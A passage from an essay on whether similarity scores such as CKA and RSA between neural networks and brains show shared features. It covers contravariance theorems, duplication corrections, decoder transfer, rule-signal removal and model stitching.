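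This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues. A purely linear network has no changes of slope, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. Their digit network had spare capacity, and they added duplicate units and units whose output goes unused, which a minimal network can't contain. Even in a minimal ReLU network, though, scaling a unit's input weights up and its output weights down to compensate changes the unit's share of the variance without changing the function.

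If the theory applies to brains, task performance is much stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score alone could be. A network that solved the same hard task would have to contain features that match the ones the brain needs, including those for a weakly encoded rule.

### Whether brains and networks meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal, but suggest that evolution might favour minimality because it saves energy. For artificial networks, they argue that a large number of weights doesn't imply many wasted units, and that larger language models keep improving because they use the extra capacity. This is plausible, but a network can use most of its units and still have many that do nearly the same thing.

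The dots task is also a poor example of a hard task, since it has only two rules and two answers. Qian and Pehlevan found other solutions to it, so the forty standard networks agreed on one because of how they were trained. Yamins and Nayebi would accept this criticism, as they recommend that neuroscientists use complex, natural tasks instead.

Results from Huang and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They studied vision transformers (image networks built like language models) trained on a large set of photographs. This task is much harder than remembering three bits. Using their method, they found alternatives that differed more from the original network than independently trained networks did, and even more than untrained ones did. One possible reply is that the alternatives contain the same features with different weights, and that a raw similarity score would exaggerate the difference.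 Matching individual features inside these networks could settle whether the features are the same.

Small errors matter too. In the approximate version of the second theorem, a mismatch $e$ at the last layer guarantees only that

$$\text{fraction of well-matched units}\ \geq\ 1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d},$$

where $\theta$ is how closely a pair must match to count and $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow from one layer to the one before it. Take layers of 100 units with a variance of 1 each, and require 90% of units to match at $\theta=0.9$. Even if errors don't grow at all, linear predictivity at the last layer must be 0.999. If they can triple at each of four layers, it must exceed 0.9999998. The real constants are unknown, and actual networks may match far better than this worst case. But no comparison with a brain comes close to this accuracy, so at present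 the theorem offers a possible explanation of similarity more than a guarantee about any measured pair.

### Raw scores still depend on duplication

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". Their own results make an exception for RSA and CKA as researchers usually compute them. Suppose two networks use the same two unrelated features at equal strength. One has $M$ copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Each predicts the other perfectly by linear regression, but

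$$\text{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

This is 0.80 for two copies and 0.20 for ten.

They propose a correction that counts each distinct feature once. If $f_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ across conditions, the corrected table is

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{f_jf_j^\top}{\lVert f_j\rVert^2}.$$

RSA and CKA computed from such tables both equal 1 when two minimal networks are exactly aligned. In the toy brain, the correction would raise the rule's share of the variance from 10% to 50%, so in principle it also addresses the weighting problem. An alternative version weights each feature by how strongly it affects the next layer.

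Researchers can look for duplicate units in an artificial network and merge them. This is much harder in a brain, because neurons are noisy, each voxel combines signals from many neurons, and electrodes sample only part of an area. Yamins and Nayebi give an example in which an area has $K$ patches whose response patterns are equally strong and unrelated to one another. Recording from a single patch gives a table whose cosine with the whole area's table is $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.33 for nine patches, and no correction can restore the features that the electrodes missed.

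They also prove that a linear CKA very close to 1 guarantees good linear prediction. In the notation used here, their general bound becomes

$$1-R^2\ \leq\ \sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\text{CKA})}{\gamma}},$$

where $r$ is at most the two systems' combined number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the system being predicted. In the three-component example, the rule accounts for 9% of the variance, so $R^2$ must exceed 0.91 to guarantee any trace of it. Taking $r=6$, that requires a CKA above 0.999.

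The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear predictivity should correlate with behavioural similarity more strongly than raw RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, but their collection included networks with random weights, which the theory does not cover. Repeating the comparison with only trained, accurate networks would be a fair test.

### Better performance and brain similarity

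If harder tasks force convergence, networks that perform better should match brains better. Yamins, Hong and colleagues found this pattern in their early work, and it is one of the main findings that contravariance theory is meant to explain.

The trend seems to have ended. Linsley and colleagues (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that on three benchmarks, similarity to primate vision levelled off, and in some cases fell, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may be using visual strategies that primates don't use. The near-ties between very different networks in fMRI comparisons are also consistent with the idea that performance no longer distinguishes good models of the brain from poor ones.

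This counts against the claim that better performance brings greater similarity, but less against the theorems, which concern two systems that compute the same function. A network that outperforms people at labelling photographs gives different answers from theirs, and animals did not evolve to sort photographs into benchmark categories. Noise ceilings and limited data may also flatten the curve of similarity against performance. But if the theorems apply only when two systems already agree in almost everything they do, a researcher can't use high benchmark accuracy to justify inferring shared features from a high similarity score.

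### Moving a decoder from the brain to the network

More direct tests start from the task variable. One is to train a decoder on the brain and apply it, without retraining, to the network:

1. Fit a linear decoder for the rule on the brain's responses, using some of the conditions.
2. On the same conditions, find the rotation, or the regression, that best maps the network's activity onto the brain's. Don't use the rule labels in this step.
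3. Map the network's activity on the remaining conditions and apply the brain's decoder to it.
4. Train a second decoder directly on the network, and test it on the same held-out conditions.

For the toy network that follows only choice, both decoders perform at chance, as long as choice and rule are balanced.

| Decoder trained on the network | Decoder moved from the brain | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
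| Succeeds | Succeeds | The network encodes the rule, and the mapping carries it onto the brain's rule signal |
| Succeeds | Fails | The network encodes the rule, but the mapping doesn't preserve it |
| Fails | Fails | The network has no rule signal that a linear decoder can find |
| Fails | Succeeds | Probably a confound or too little data for the direct decoder |

The second row doesn't imply different functions. When Braun and colleagues let a network drift among solutions that compute the same function, a decoder trained before the drift soon failed.

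Aligning the model with the brain by rotation gives a stricter test than aligning them by regression, because a regression can amplify a faint signal until it matches the brain's. Both methods can give misleading results when there are few conditions and many dimensions, and keeping only the largest components may discard information about the rule before the test. An untrained network is a useful control, because if it also passes, the trained network's success is only weak evidence about what training produced. Researchers can use recordings from another animal to estimate how well a transferred decoder should perform.

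### Removing the rule from the network

Researchers can test whether a score depends on the rule by subtracting the rule from the network's activity, as in the worst-case search with optimised noise, and recomputing the score. If the network was a perfect copy of the three-component recording, CKA falls from 1 to 0.995 and NBS from 1 to 0.95, while linear decoding of the rule falls from perfect to chance. If resampling the conditions moves both scores by 0.02, the drop in NBS could reveal the loss, but the drop in CKA would be too small to detect.

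The network can then finish the task with the altered activity. If it stops switching between colour and motion, it was using the signal that the researcher removed. As a control, the researcher can remove another direction with the same variance, since any large disturbance might impair the network.

In a recurrent network, the researcher has to keep removing the rule signal throughout the trial. In Qian and Pehlevan's task, for instance, the cue stays on, so a network could rebuild the signal within a few time steps. If a network still switches correctly after a thorough removal, it must be using a nonlinear signal or one outside the units that the researcher altered.

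The two results are more informative together than separately. If removing the rule both stops the switching and clearly lowers the score, the network depends on a signal that also contributes to its similarity with the brain. If the switching stops but the score barely changes, the score was not evidence about the rule. With recorded brain activity, a researcher can test only whether removing the signal lowers the score, because deleting it from a data file doesn't change what the animal did.

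### Running the network on brain activity

Machine-learning researchers use *model stitching* to test whether one network can use another's activity. They join the first half of one network to the second half of another with a simple trained layer and measure how well the combined network performs. Almudévar and Ortega's accuracy test is based on this method. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that stitching results are easier to interpret than a CKA value, which has no intuitive meaning on its own.

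In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) argue that if a network layer truly corresponds to a brain region, the network should be able to recognise the object when the region's activity replaces the layer's. Across three data sets, activity from every region along the ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for object recognition, worked best as a replacement for a late layer's activity, whereas conventional scores had tended to pair early regions with early layers.

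The test measures whether the network can do the task using what it shares with the brain, which no similarity score measures, but it is biased toward late layers. The later the layer, the less processing remains, and at the last layer a map from brain activity is little more than a decoder for the object's category. Early visual regions might fit late layers just because they carry some easily extracted category information, even if they process images much as early layers do. Training the map to reproduce the layer's activity, without using category labels, reduces this problem. Confounds like the one between animals and curved outlines could still distort the results.

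For the dots task, a researcher could train a network to remember a brief cue, then replace the network's activity after the cue with mapped activity from the monkey's brain. The researcher would then present identical dots after inserting activity from colour trials and after inserting activity from motion trials. If the network's answers follow the monkey's rule, the monkey's brain activity contains a rule signal that the network's own mechanism can use. Testing whether the monkey's brain uses the same signal would still require an experiment on the monkey.
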